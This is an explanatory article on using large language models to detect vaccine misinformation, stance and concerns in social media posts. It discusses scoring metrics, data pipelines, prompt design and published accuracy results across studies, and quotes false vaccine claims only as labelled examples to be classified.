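# Large language models for classifying vaccine misinformation on social media: accuracy across languages and the need for local validation

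## What does it mean to classify a vaccine post as misinformation?

Vaccine misinformation is any false or misleading claim about vaccines, whether or not the person posting it intends to mislead. Researchers and public-health agencies look for it on social media by sorting posts into categories, and in recent years they have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do the sorting. The model receives a post and instructions, and returns a label such as "misinformation" or "not misinformation". Any system that assigns posts to a fixed set of labels is a classifier, whether it uses a language model or a list of keywords. An agency can then use the label counts to decide which rumours to answer, and where.

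### Why agencies listen, and why they automate

Health agencies use the term social listening for the wider practice of collecting and analysing public conversation, online and offline, to learn what people ask, believe and fear. The term comes from marketing, where companies track talk about their brands. *Using Machine Learning Technology* (White, Gombert and colleagues, 2023) describes the public-health version as broader because it also draws on search trends, community feedback and data from the health system. Its main attraction is speed. *Monitoring stance towards vaccination in twitter messages* (Kunneman, Lambooij and colleagues, 2020), a study by Dutch universities and the Dutch public health institute, adds that the data arrive continuously and that people volunteer them, unlike survey responses.

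Misinformation can make people less willing to be vaccinated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit of language models that label vaccine posts, cites an estimate that misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic cut the share of people who would definitely accept a vaccine by 6.2 to 6.4 percentage points in the UK and US. A loss of that size would be serious for measles, because the Pan American Health Organization wants at least 95% of every community to have two doses, a margin of only five points. In November 2026, the organization withdrew the measles elimination status of three countries where the virus had circulated continuously for a year or more, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). Maxmen (2026) reports in *US Has Lost Measles Elimination Status, Global Health Authorities Say* that US outbreaks over the past two years have made more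 than 8,000 people ill and cost roughly $125 million.

The main reason to automate classification is the volume of posts. White and colleagues report that the World Health Organization's listening platform, EARS, collected 215 million posts about COVID-19 between December 2020 and February 2022. That is nearly half a million a day. At ten seconds a post, reading them all would take more than 160 people working eight hours a day without a break. In *A Platform for Investigating Public Health Content with Efficient Concern Classification*, Li, Stureborg and colleagues (2025) list EARS among the platforms that have closed or gone without maintenance. They attribute this to more expensive and restricted access to social media data, and to changes in government policy and funding.

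### Five different labelling tasks

"Classifying vaccine posts" can mean at least five things, and published work does not always keep them apart:

- Relevance: is the post about human vaccination at all? A warning to rabbit owners to get their animals inoculated is not.
- Sentiment: what feeling does the post express, positive, negative or neutral?
- Stance: does the post support vaccination, oppose it or stay neutral?
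- Type of concern: which worry does it raise, such as side effects, or pressure from the state?
- Misinformation: does it make a false or misleading claim?

The answers are surprisingly independent of one another. All seven posts in this table are invented, and all are relevant. MMR is the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella.

| Invented post | Sentiment | Stance | Concern | Misinformation? |
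|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Three weeks' wait for a measles shot, in an outbreak! Whoever runs this clinic should resign." | Negative | Supports | None about the vaccine | No |
| "My son ran a high fever a week after his MMR. Rough night." | Negative | Unclear | Health risks | No |
| "Does the MMR cause autism? My cousin keeps sending me videos." | Worried | Unclear | Health risks | No |
| "Had my flu shot this morning and my phone reception has never been better." | Positive | Probably supports | None, if a joke | No, if a joke |
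| "Nobody is putting a needle in my kids. My family, my decision." | Negative | Opposes | Individual rights | No |
| "One measles shot and you're immune for life, guaranteed. Zero side effects." | Positive | Supports | None | Yes |
| "Since 1995, more US deaths reported after the measles vaccine than from measles. Official data." | Neutral | Opposes, by implication | Health risks | Yes, misleading |

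Sentiment and stance are the two concepts people most often confuse. The clinic post is angry because its writer wants the vaccine. *Dynamics of the Negative Discourse Toward COVID-19 Vaccines* gives an example from earlier work, a sentence that calls the diseases vaccines prevent horrible, which uses negative words but expresses a favourable stance. Kunneman and colleagues measured how well sentiment can stand in for stance. The Dutch institute was using a commercial monitoring tool that counted positive and negative words. On Dutch tweets from 2012 to 2017, that tool found messages opposed to vaccination with an F1 score of 0.25, where F1 (explained below) runs from 0 to 1. A classifier trained on tweets that people had labelled for stance reached 0.36, which is better but still poor, and the researchers recommended keeping a person involved.

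Whether a post is about vaccines is also a separate question from whether it voices a concern about them. Li and colleagues built a classifier for 24 kinds of vaccine concern, arranged as five broad categories and 19 narrower ones. They then tested it as a relevance filter, counting a passage as about vaccines if the classifier found any concern in it. On 500 hand-labelled passages from websites that attack vaccination, this method was right 65% of the time, compared with 95% for a classifier trained on relevance alone. Many passages discuss vaccines without voicing a concern, and the concern classifier also seems to have found concerns in passages that had none.

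The most important distinction is between stance and misinformation. Opposing vaccination is an opinion, and a person can hold it without saying anything false. In *Insta-VAX*, Zhou, Chakraborti and colleagues (2021) had people label 4,997 English-language Instagram posts for both. They found 1,373 anti-vaccine posts and 1,115 posts with misinformation, with 1,101 in both groups. About one in five anti-vaccine posts (272) therefore contained no misinformation; their example is an advertisement for anti-vaccine bracelets. An agency that treated every anti-vaccine post as misinformation would have misclassified all 272. The overlap is probably somewhat inflated, because the labelling rules counted any explicit claim that vaccines are unnecessary or unsafe as misinformation, which brings the definitions of the two categories close together.

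Only 14 posts in that sample were like the invented post that guarantees lifelong immunity, containing misinformation without being anti-vaccine. *The Information Ecosystem of Online Groups with Anti- and Pro-vaccine Views* (2021), a study of Facebook groups, warns that a false claim in a post does not show that an anti-vaccine group wrote it. The safest design is to classify stance and misinformation separately. *Assessment of the Cultural Nuances in COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake*, which compares English and Spanish Facebook posts in Tarrant County, Texas, uses separate labels for stance, misinformation and topic.

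Questions should be handled separately from claims. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism repeats the words of a well-known false claim without asserting it, and a classifier that reacts to the words will flag the post. There are probably many such parents, since a poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that more people are uncertain about common vaccine myths than definitely believe them. People who are unsure need answers, and labelling their questions as misinformation hides that need. EARS therefore had a separate question detector, which discarded rhetorical questions. This exclusion matters because someone who asks "Why do you think they're hiding the data?" is claiming that data are being hidden.

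The last post in the table is invented, but it resembles a real one, and it is the hardest to classify. In November 2026 a headline spread on X, Facebook and Instagram claiming that measles vaccines were "linked to" 1,700% more deaths than measles infection since 1995. CEDMO's *Measles threat downplayed in posts misrepresenting vaccine safety* (2026), a fact check by the news agency AFP, traces the claim to a misreading of a US vaccine safety database. A report in such a database shows that a death followed a vaccination, not that the vaccine caused it. The comparison is also misleading because millions of children receive the vaccine every year, so some will die of unrelated causes soon afterwards, while measles deaths are few largely because of the vaccine. The invented post drops "linked to" and gives only the count, so a checker who looked up the number would find nothing wrong with it.

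Misleading posts that aren't false may do more damage than outright falsehoods. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined survey experiments with viewing figures for 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook in early 2021, according to *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered the intention to vaccinate by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per US user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines lowered it by an estimated 2.28 points, 46 times as much. The flagged links were more persuasive per view, but they drew only 0.3% of views. One accurate *Chicago Tribune* story, about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, drew more than six times as many views as all the flagged links together. These are modelled effects on intentions,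 and the researchers did not observe actual vaccinations. If "misinformation" means only false posts, a classifier will miss the more influential material. Widening the definition to include misleading posts may lead it to flag a newspaper's correct report of a death, and people disagree about where to draw that line.

### From keyword lists to language models

The oldest method is a keyword search, which selects any post containing words such as "vaccine" or "jab". It is easy to run and check, and it works quite well for finding posts about vaccines. In the test by Li and colleagues, 99% of the passages that a keyword classifier selected were about vaccines, though it missed about one relevant passage in ten because the wording was unusual. Keywords are much less help in identifying stance or misinformation, since supporters and opponents use the same vocabulary. A trained classifier goes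 further by learning which patterns of words go with which label, using some thousands of posts that people have labelled by hand. Since 2018, many researchers have started with BERT, a Google language model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text, and fine-tuned it by training it further on their own labelled posts. The resulting classifier is specific to its task and, usually, to the period its examples came from.

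A large language model is a much bigger neural network (a mathematical function with, typically, billions of adjustable numbers). Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. A user can therefore describe the task in ordinary words, either with instructions alone (a zero-shot prompt) or with instructions and a few labelled examples (a few-shot prompt). Nobody has to label thousands of posts before work starts, and an agency that wants a new category can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon. The model may also recognise the autism claim as false without an example, using knowledge from its training text. Users still need labelled posts to check the model's answers, but this step is easy to skip because the model produces labels without it.

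Researchers can also combine these approaches. Li and colleagues found GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, too slow and expensive to run on all their text, so they had it label 10,000 passages for concerns and trained a BERT classifier on its answers. This smaller model then labelled 186,000 passages in 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. However, it could also reproduce any systematic mistakes in GPT-4's labels.

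### How to score a classifier

Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its output with reference labels that people assigned to the same posts. For example, if 100 of 1,000 posts contain misinformation, a classifier might flag 150 posts and be right about 80 of them.

| | Misinformation, by the reference labels | Not misinformation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 | 150 |
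| Not flagged | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four inner cells. For comparison, the right-hand column below shows the scores on the same posts for a classifier that never flags anything.

| Measure | What it tells | Calculation | Score | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of misinformation posts that the classifier flags | 80 / 100 | 0.80 | 0 |
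| Specificity | Share of other posts that it leaves alone | 830 / 900 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | 80 / 150 | 0.53 | undefined |
| Accuracy | Share of all posts with the right label | (80 + 830) / 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| F1 | Precision and recall combined | 2 × 0.53 × 0.80 / (0.53 + 0.80) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | Average F1 over both classes | (0.64 + 0.95) / 2 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
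| Kappa | Agreement beyond chance | (0.91 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) | 0.59 | 0 |

Accuracy is the most intuitive of these figures but the least useful here. Because most posts are not misinformation, the classifier that flags nothing scores 0.90, only one percentage point below the one that catches 80 of the 100 misinformation posts. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the classes become more unbalanced.

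F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing. F1 ignores the 830 posts that the classifier correctly did not flag. Macro-F1 includes them by calculating a second F1 with "not misinformation" as the target (0.95 here) and averaging the two scores with equal weight.

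Kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. The classifier flags 15% of posts as misinformation, and the reference labels flag 10%. If the two were unrelated, they would agree on "misinformation" for 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% of posts and on "not misinformation" for 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%, for a total of 78% agreement by chance. Actual agreement is 91%, which is 13 points above chance out of a possible 22, so kappa is 13/22, or 0.59. Researchers use the same formula to compare two human labellers.

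Zhou and colleagues chose macro-F1 for their Instagram posts because the classes were unequal. A classifier that always answered "not misinformation" would have been right for about 78% of their labelled posts but scored a macro-F1 of only 0.44. But macro-F1 can also overstate how well a classifier detects misinformation. In the worked example, macro-F1 is 0.79, while F1 for misinformation, the class the agency cares about, is 0.64, and nearly half of the flagged posts are not misinformation. Precision also drops when misinformation is rarer, even if recall and specificity stay the same. A single score is therefore hard to interpret without the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

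## How does a language model label a post, step by step?

Accuracy scores describe only the posts that a classifier receives and labels, and many posts are never labeled. *Brazilian Social Media Anti-vaccine Information Disorder Dataset* (Cardenuto, Monari and colleagues, 2026) released nearly four million Telegram posts from 119 Brazilian anti-vaccine channels, covering January 2020 to June 2025. It documents the processing in enough detail to show where posts drop out.

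| Posts in the Telegram dataset | Number | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 3,998,633 | 100% |
| Contain any text | 3,345,088 | 84% |
| Have an identified language | 2,947,303 | 74% |
| Have a relevance label (about vaccines or not) | 2,630,632 | 66% |
| Labelled as about vaccines | 407,723 | 10% |

These labels cover only relevance. To get misinformation labels, an agency would have to run a second prompt over the 407,723 posts in the last row.

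### Collecting posts

Researchers first lose posts when they choose a platform. Cardenuto and colleagues reviewed 164 Brazilian fact-checking articles about vaccines from 2024, and the articles named Instagram most often, followed by Facebook, X and then Telegram. The team chose Telegram because its terms allow data collection for research, while X charged more than they could afford.

They then looked for channels with at least 1,000 members, starting from a list of known anti-vaccine channels and adding ones that Telegram recommended as similar. They also searched for terms such as "V@c1n@" and "picada veneno" ("poison jab"). They collected the chosen channels' posts on any subject, so the data includes posts about vaccines that never use the word "vaccine", but most of the posts are about something else.

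The alternative is to search for individual posts by keyword. Dos Santos, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)*, did this with messages from public Brazilian WhatsApp groups. Their keywords included the disguised spellings "vachina", which appeared 1,487 times, and "v4c1n4", which appeared 14 times. They dropped vaccine brand names because these brought in too many unrelated messages, so the search missed messages that named a vaccine only by its brand.

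Some Telegram posts had changed before anyone collected them. When Brazil's Supreme Court orders a message removed, a notice replaces the text, so a classifier receives the notice instead of the original message. Channels also disappeared or went private during the study.

### Identifying the language

Cardenuto and colleagues used langdetect, a free program that identifies a text's language by comparing its short character sequences with a typical profile for each language. They accepted a result if the program's confidence was at least 0.5. For 1,051,330 posts (26%), the result was "unknown". Some of these contained only a web address, and the roughly 650,000 posts with no text probably make up much of the rest.

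A wrong language label is harder to notice than "unknown". *Mapping Languages* (2020) tested langdetect and similar tools on a wide range of languages and found that they assign text in a language they don't cover to one they do. If an agency keeps only the posts marked as Portuguese, it will lose some Portuguese posts and let in some in other languages.

Short informal posts are especially difficult for language identifiers because developers usually train them on long, formal text, as *The growing amplification of social media* (2020) explains. The tools are least accurate on rarer languages. In a test from *Language Detection For Short Text Messages In Social Media* (2016), Google's CLD2 tool had an F1 score of 0.86 across raw tweets but only 0.71 when every language counted equally. That result is a decade old, but posts that mix languages remain a problem. *IndicTriMix* (2026) reports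 that conventional identifiers, built for text in one language, are poorly suited to these posts, and it trains models to identify the language of each word instead.

### Removing duplicates

People copy and forward messages. The Telegram dataset keeps the forwards, which make up 588,913 of its posts (15%). Dos Santos and colleagues used embeddings to remove near-duplicates from their WhatsApp messages. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They grouped messages whose embeddings were almost identical and kept only the first in each group, which removed 5.18% of the messages.

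Removing near-duplicate posts before labeling saves money and stops one viral message from dominating a test set. It also discards how often people shared the message, which may be what an agency most wants to know. It seems better to label one copy and store the number of copies with it. Near-duplicates can also differ by a single important word, such as "not", and the label on the retained copy would then be wrong for the copies that differ.

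### Filtering for relevance

Cardenuto and colleagues used Sabiá-3, a language model that the Brazilian company Maritaca AI specialised in Portuguese, to find the posts about vaccines. In their prompt, also in Portuguese, they told the model to act as an expert in text analysis and public health. They listed five signs that a post was relevant, including vaccination policy and conspiracy theories about vaccines, and told the model to answer only "SIM" or "NÃO" (yes or no).

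Three experts labelled 600 posts to test the prompt. They agreed well (average kappa 0.866), and Sabiá-3 reached an F1 score of 0.90 against their labels. However, 47% of the test posts were about vaccines, compared with 16% of the posts that Sabiá-3 labelled in the whole dataset. Sabiá-3's "yes" answers are therefore probably wrong more often in the whole dataset than in the test.

A language model finds some of the relevant text that keywords miss. In the relevance test by Li and colleagues, recall was 97% for GPT-4, 96% for a small BERT model trained on GPT-4's labels, and 90% for keywords. But BERT may flag too much. Li and colleagues counted it as a success when BERT flagged a passage about boosting the immune system and new technologies for disease prevention, but the passage never mentions vaccination, and a stricter reader would call it a false positive.

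To save computation, a small model can filter posts before the main model labels them. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (Stanley, Datta and colleagues, 2026) studied YouTube comments by people who regretted being vaccinated. Its filter was a small model that estimates whether one text implies another. The filter kept a comment if it put the probability that the comment implied a statement that it discusses vaccines at 1% or more. Even with this low threshold, only 243,547 of 600,000 comments passed. The rest never reached the main model, so it could not recover any that the filter had wrongly removed.

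The text of a post that passes the filter may still lack context. About a quarter of the Telegram posts are replies, and 1.4 million posts come with an image, video or other file. A model that receives only the text "Exactly what happened to my aunt" has no information about what happened to her.

### Writing the prompt

The prompt below is invented. It asks for misinformation and stance separately, and it includes one example for each stance.

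> You will read one social media post about vaccines. Give it two labels.
>
> CLAIM: Choose "misinformation" if the post asserts something about vaccines that is false, or that misleads by leaving out essential context. Otherwise choose "none". A sincere question is not a claim, but a rhetorical question can be. Opinions and personal experiences count as misinformation only if they include a false or misleading claim.
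>
> STANCE: Choose "supports", "opposes" or "neutral or unclear", whether or not the post is accurate.
>
> If you cannot judge the post without a missing image, link or earlier message, choose "cannot tell" for both labels.
>
> Examples:
>
> "Second dose done. One less thing to worry about." = {"claim": "none", "stance": "supports"}
>
> "That shot rewrites your DNA. Keep it away from my kids." = {"claim": "misinformation", "stance": "opposes"}
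>
> "Can the flu vaccine give you flu?" = {"claim": "none", "stance": "neutral or unclear"}
>
> Return only the two labels, in the same format as the examples.
>
> Post to label: [the text of the post]

A program inserts the posts into the prompt one at a time and sends each completed prompt to the model. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At zero, the model always selects the most probable token.

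Without definitions, the model relies on whatever "misinformation" meant in its training text. Dos Santos and colleagues' few-shot prompt, for example, asked for a 0 or a 1 and gave eight labelled examples but no definition. The language of the prompt can also affect the labels.

### Do examples help?

Most of the careful comparisons of prompts used models from 2023 and 2024, which are now well behind the best ones. The scores are out of date, but the comparisons still show that a prompt that works well with one model may not work well with another.

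In *Optimizing Social Media Annotation of HPV Vaccine Skepticism and Misinformation*, Sun, Pendyala and colleagues (2024) tested how well seven models identified the stance of tweets about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 30 and chose them either at random or in equal numbers for each stance ("stratified"). They also compared a basic prompt with a detailed one that defined each stance and warned that mistakes could have serious consequences.

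The best result was a macro-F1 of 0.90, from GPT-4 Turbo with the detailed prompt and six stratified examples. The researchers recommend this set-up, but the evidence for it is weak because the same prompt scored 0.89 with no examples and 0.90 with three. The test set had only about 31 neutral tweets, which determine a third of the macro-F1, so one or two tweets could account for the difference. The researchers also discarded every tweet on which their three annotators disagreed (294 of 1,050), which made the task easier than real monitoring.

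In the same experiment, adding three stratified examples to the detailed prompt had a larger effect on Mixtral, an open-weight model, raising its score from 0.64 to 0.84. GPT-4o-mini scored highest with no examples. Adding 30 random examples to the basic prompt lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.86 to 0.81. On the WhatsApp messages, dos Santos and colleagues found that the gains for a small Llama model levelled off at about eight examples.

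The definition in the detailed prompt also mixed two labels, stance and misinformation, by counting "skeptical or inaccurate statements" as being against vaccination.

### One question at a time, or all at once?

A post can raise several concerns, so a classifier for 24 kinds of concern must make 24 yes-or-no decisions about it. Zhu, Stureborg and Dhingra (2024) compared seven ways of asking a language model for these decisions in *Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification of Online Vaccine Concerns*. They tested them on 200 expert-labelled passages from anti-vaccine blogs, using VaxConcerns, the scheme that Li and colleagues later adopted. Three of the seven are enough to show the pattern.

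| How the prompt asks about the concerns | Input tokens per passage | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, GPT-4 | F1, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 in one request | 1,179 | 0.640 | 0.771 | 0.783 |
| Broad concerns first, then the narrower ones under each "yes" | 507 | 0.597 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| One yes/no question per concern | 4,100 | 0.618 | 0.787 | 0.775 |

GPT-4 with one question per concern had the highest score in the study, 0.787, compared with 0.704 for the best method using paid non-expert labellers. But it cost 9.4 times as much as the staged method, which scored almost the same. The risk with the staged method is that if the model misses a broad concern, it never receives the questions about the narrower ones.

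Li and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, found the opposite a year later. GPT-4 scored 0.69 when prompted for all 24 labels together and 0.51 when prompted for one at a time. Recall was 0.68 both ways, but precision fell from 0.75 to 0.46 with separate questions, which produced many more false alarms. One possible reason is that each single-question prompt still included all 24 definitions, whereas Zhu and colleagues included only the concern in question. The two teams also averaged their scores differently. There is no general rule, and neither study used social media posts, so an agency would have to test both designs on its own posts.

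### Reading the answer

A program has to turn the model's reply into a label, but the reply may not contain one. Sun and colleagues received replies with two stances, invented stances, apologies and endless repetition. Their program searched each reply for a valid label, and a person read the ambiguous replies. Zhu and colleagues found that two small Llama 2 models broke the required format too often to be usable. Showing a model a sample of the format greatly reduced these errors, and GPT-4 rarely made them. Stanley and colleagues forced the model to produce a fixed format, which many programs can now do, but a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong.

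In the Telegram dataset, Sabiá-3 gave no usable answer for 1,368,001 posts, about a third of the total. Even if these include every post without text, at least 714,000 of them contained text. Cardenuto and colleagues attribute the gaps to very short posts, such as those under five words. But a short post can still make a complete false claim, as "Vacina mata" ("vaccines kill") does in two words. If a program records a missing answer as "no", posts like this are not counted as misinformation, which is why the invented prompt includes "cannot tell" as an option.

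Answers can also vary from run to run. In *Accuracy of a Large Language Model in Distinguishing Anti- And Pro-vaccination Messages* (Kim, Kim and Jo, 2024), GPT-3.5 labeled each of 1,000 messages about the HPV vaccine 20 times. On Facebook posts, a single run matched the human label 68% of the time, a majority vote of three runs 73%, and a majority vote of 20 runs 76%. *Large Language Models' Accuracy in Emulating Human Experts' Evaluation of Public Sentiments* (Kim and Kim, 2025), by two of the same researchers, repeated the exercise with messages about heated tobacco products. GPT-4 Turbo scored 80.6% on Facebook posts with one run, 81.3% with three and 81.7% with 20.

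Three runs gave more than 99% of the accuracy of 20 runs, but a single run already gave 98.6%. Repeated runs were worth the expense with GPT-3.5, but hardly so with GPT-4 Turbo. Voting across runs removes only random variation, so if a model misreads a joke the same way every time, all 20 votes will be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo still mislabelled 18% of the posts after 20 runs.

### Training a model instead of prompting it

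An agency with hundreds or thousands of labelled posts can use them to fine-tune a model. Changing all of a large model's billions of numbers takes a lot of computing power, so most researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original numbers unchanged and trains a small correction to them.

Much of a language model consists of large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Suppose that one of them, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and r columns, and A with r rows and 4,096 columns. If x is the input to this part of the model, the output changes from Wx to

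Wx + (α/r) × BAx

where α sets the strength of the correction. With r = 16, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of W. For each training post, the program checks how much probability the model gave to the correct label, then adjusts A and B slightly to increase it. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026), a study for African settings, used r = 16 and α = 32 and went through its training examples three times.

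The hardware needed to fine-tune a model is affordable. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) reports that training 0.23% of a model's 14 billion parameters to classify hate speech took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

Whether fine-tuning beats prompting seems to depend partly on how many labelled posts are available. Sun and colleagues had about 378 tweets for training, and their fine-tuned Llama 3 70B scored 0.77, compared with 0.87 with the detailed prompt alone. Stanley and colleagues had 1,600 comments, and fine-tuning raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B for detecting regret to 0.81, from 0.73 when prompted with no examples and 0.77 with a few. This matched a prompted model almost nine times its size. These are also 2024 models, and the tasks differ, so the number of examples may not fully explain the difference.

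A cheaper method reuses the embeddings from the duplicate check. A language model converts each post into a list of numbers, x, without writing an answer. A simple classifier called logistic regression then multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, z, and converts that score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training sets only these weights, which takes seconds on an ordinary computer. With 950 labelled WhatsApp messages, dos Santos and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.79 this way, the same as GPT-5.1 with eight examples in its prompt. This is a sensible first method to try for an agency that already has several hundred labelled posts, but every new category requires new labelled posts, whereas a prompt needs only a new definition.

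### Turning labels into trends

The last step combines the labels into a summary an agency can read, such as the share of posts that raise a concern each month. The choice of denominator can change this kind of figure. Vaccine posts make up 10% of all posts in the Telegram dataset but 16% of those that Sabiá-3 labeled successfully. Adding up the views of a message and its forwarded copies would count some views twice, because Telegram already includes views of the copies in the message's total.

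Combining labels can also multiply errors. Li and colleagues split about 12,000 articles into 186,000 passages, or about 15 per article, and marked an article as raising a concern if any of its passages did. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of passages, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about a quarter of the articles that do not raise the concern.

Results for rare categories need particular caution. Li and colleagues report that conspiracy concerns rose by 61% after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, from 1.5% of articles (roughly 15) to 2.5% (roughly 21). In their own test, the classifier that produced those figures missed all four passages that experts thought it should have labeled as conspiracy.

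## How accurate are the labels in English?

In published tests on English posts, the best prompted models match human stance labels on between 80% and a little over 90% of vaccine posts. Weaker models match two-thirds or fewer. These figures are the baseline for judging other languages, but they measure stance rather than misinformation. The most recent English tests of misinformation labels use posts about cancer or general news, so even in English, most of the evidence on how well current models detect vaccine misinformation is indirect.

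### Stance and hesitancy

The highest scores come from Annan, Eiden and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis and Hesitancy Analysis*. They tested four models on 7,515 posts from X, Reddit and YouTube, written between 2011 and 2021, about the HPV vaccine, the MMR vaccine or vaccines in general. Some of the researchers work for Merck, which makes HPV and MMR vaccines. Annotators with a medical background labelled the posts, with very high agreement (kappa 0.93). The researchers call their first task sentiment analysis, but it is closer to stance detection because the labels record whether a post is favourable to vaccines.

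GPT-4 was well ahead of the other models, with an F1 of 0.93 for both positive and negative posts and 0.90 for neutral ones. It did equally well on all three platforms. Claude 3 Sonnet, from Anthropic, scored between 0.69 and 0.82 on the three classes, and GPT-3.5 scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Llama 2 scored only 0.14 on neutral posts.

The second task was to detect vaccine hesitancy, meaning reluctance or delay in accepting an available vaccine. GPT-4's F1 was 0.85, compared with 0.82 for Claude 3 Sonnet, 0.71 for GPT-3.5 and 0.51 for Llama 2. The models also had to sort the reason for hesitancy into three World Health Organization categories: lack of confidence in vaccines, complacency about the disease, and inconvenience. Complacency was the hardest category for GPT-4, and about three in ten of its complacency labels were wrong.

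Two newer models scored lower on a different set of posts. *Beyond Accuracy* tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both "reasoning" models that work through a problem in text before answering. On 3,060 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from the winter of 2020–21, their macro-F1 scores for stance were 0.82 and 0.80. Each tweet's reference label was the majority choice of three people, but nobody reported how often they agreed. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the reference labels.

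*The shifting landscape of vaccine discourse* (Gyawali, Caragea and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. On 500 hand-labelled posts from X, the model matched the human label 66% of the time. It found 93% of the posts that opposed vaccines, but nearly half of the posts it labelled "against" did not oppose them. These figures imply that the model labelled about 48% of the posts "against", compared with 28% for the human labellers. The researchers then used the model to label 240,000 posts, and warned readers to rely on the direction of the trends and not on the exact proportions.

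All these samples contain a fairly even mix of stances, but real discussion of vaccines often does not. Four experts at a Swiss university labelled 1,000 random English tweets about vaccination from December 2019 to March 2022. At least three agreed on 756 tweets, and 74% of those were neutral. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that a classifier that always answers "neutral" would do well on such data. It would score 0.74, just ahead of the paid crowdworkers who labelled the same tweets (0.73). GPT-4 scored between 0.72 and 0.80, depending on the prompt. Three other models scored between 0.43 and 0.76, and a simple word-counting tool scored 0.66. The crowdworkers identified only 8% of the tweets that opposed vaccination (about four out of 49).

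Every method did better on the roughly 280 tweets where all four experts agreed, and the best GPT-4 prompt reached 0.91 on them. No prompt got above 0.80 on the full 756 tweets, so that prompt was right on at most 74% of the tweets where one expert dissented. The test excluded the 244 tweets on which the experts were more divided.

Fine-tuning can make a small model better than a large one. *From digital traces to public vaccination behaviors* (Oh, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) used 4,000 English tweets, hand-labelled for whether the writer described getting a COVID-19 vaccine, intended to get one, or shared information about it. GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned on 3,200 of the tweets and tested on the other 800. It had the best score on 11 of 12 measures, ahead of the full-size GPT-4o prompted with examples. This fits earlier results from Sun and Stanley and their colleagues, in which fine-tuning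 beat prompting only with the larger training set. However, only about 3% of the tweets expressed an intention either way, so the test set probably included about eight people who planned to refuse the vaccine.

Oh and colleagues also compared the labels with data from outside social media, which is unusual. The monthly number of tweets about getting vaccinated rose and fell with the number of doses given in the US (a correlation of 0.76), while stated intentions did not. This is encouraging for tracking trends, but it does not show that the individual labels are right, because a classifier that missed the same share of tweets every month would produce the same correlation.

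### Misinformation

*Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 with a panel of 18 university students, using posts on many subjects from a fact-checking dataset. GPT-4 Turbo was right 67% of the time and the panel 70%. Telling the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 72%.

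The model's score is close to the human panel's, but neither is good. The published percentages fit a test of 61 posts, 44 of them misinformation, so answering "misinformation" every time would also have been right 72% of the time. (The paper gives the share of misinformation as 88%, which would make this baseline even higher.) By the same arithmetic, GPT-4 Turbo's score of 67% means that it correctly labeled only five of the 17 accurate posts. The researchers had also picked the panel partly for its precision against these same fact-checking labels, which inflates the human score.

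The most up-to-date test is in *Beyond Binary Detection* (Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues, 2026), which uses posts from Reddit's cancer forums. Two experts in cancer care labelled 400 posts. They agreed well on whether a post contained misinformation (kappa 0.85), and an experienced oncologist settled their disagreements. The researchers used 390 of these posts to test 21 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in 2026. They scored the models by weighted F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 0.896, when its prompt included two examples of each class.

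These 400 posts were not a random sample, because misinformation was rare in the forums. The researchers had four models screen the forum posts, then drew 200 that all four had flagged as misinformation and 200 that all four had cleared. This left out the borderline posts on which models disagree. The experts still found only 161 misinformation posts in the whole set, so at least 39 of the 200 flagged posts, or about one in five, were wrongly flagged.

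The researchers ran two models with almost identical test scores, GPT-4o (0.891) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (0.893), on all 133,813 remaining posts. GPT-4o flagged 2,933 posts and Gemini flagged 3,680. Only 1,730 posts were flagged by both, which is 35% of those flagged by at least one model. An agency that relied on the test scores would have treated the models as interchangeable, even though its choice would have considerably changed which posts it answered.

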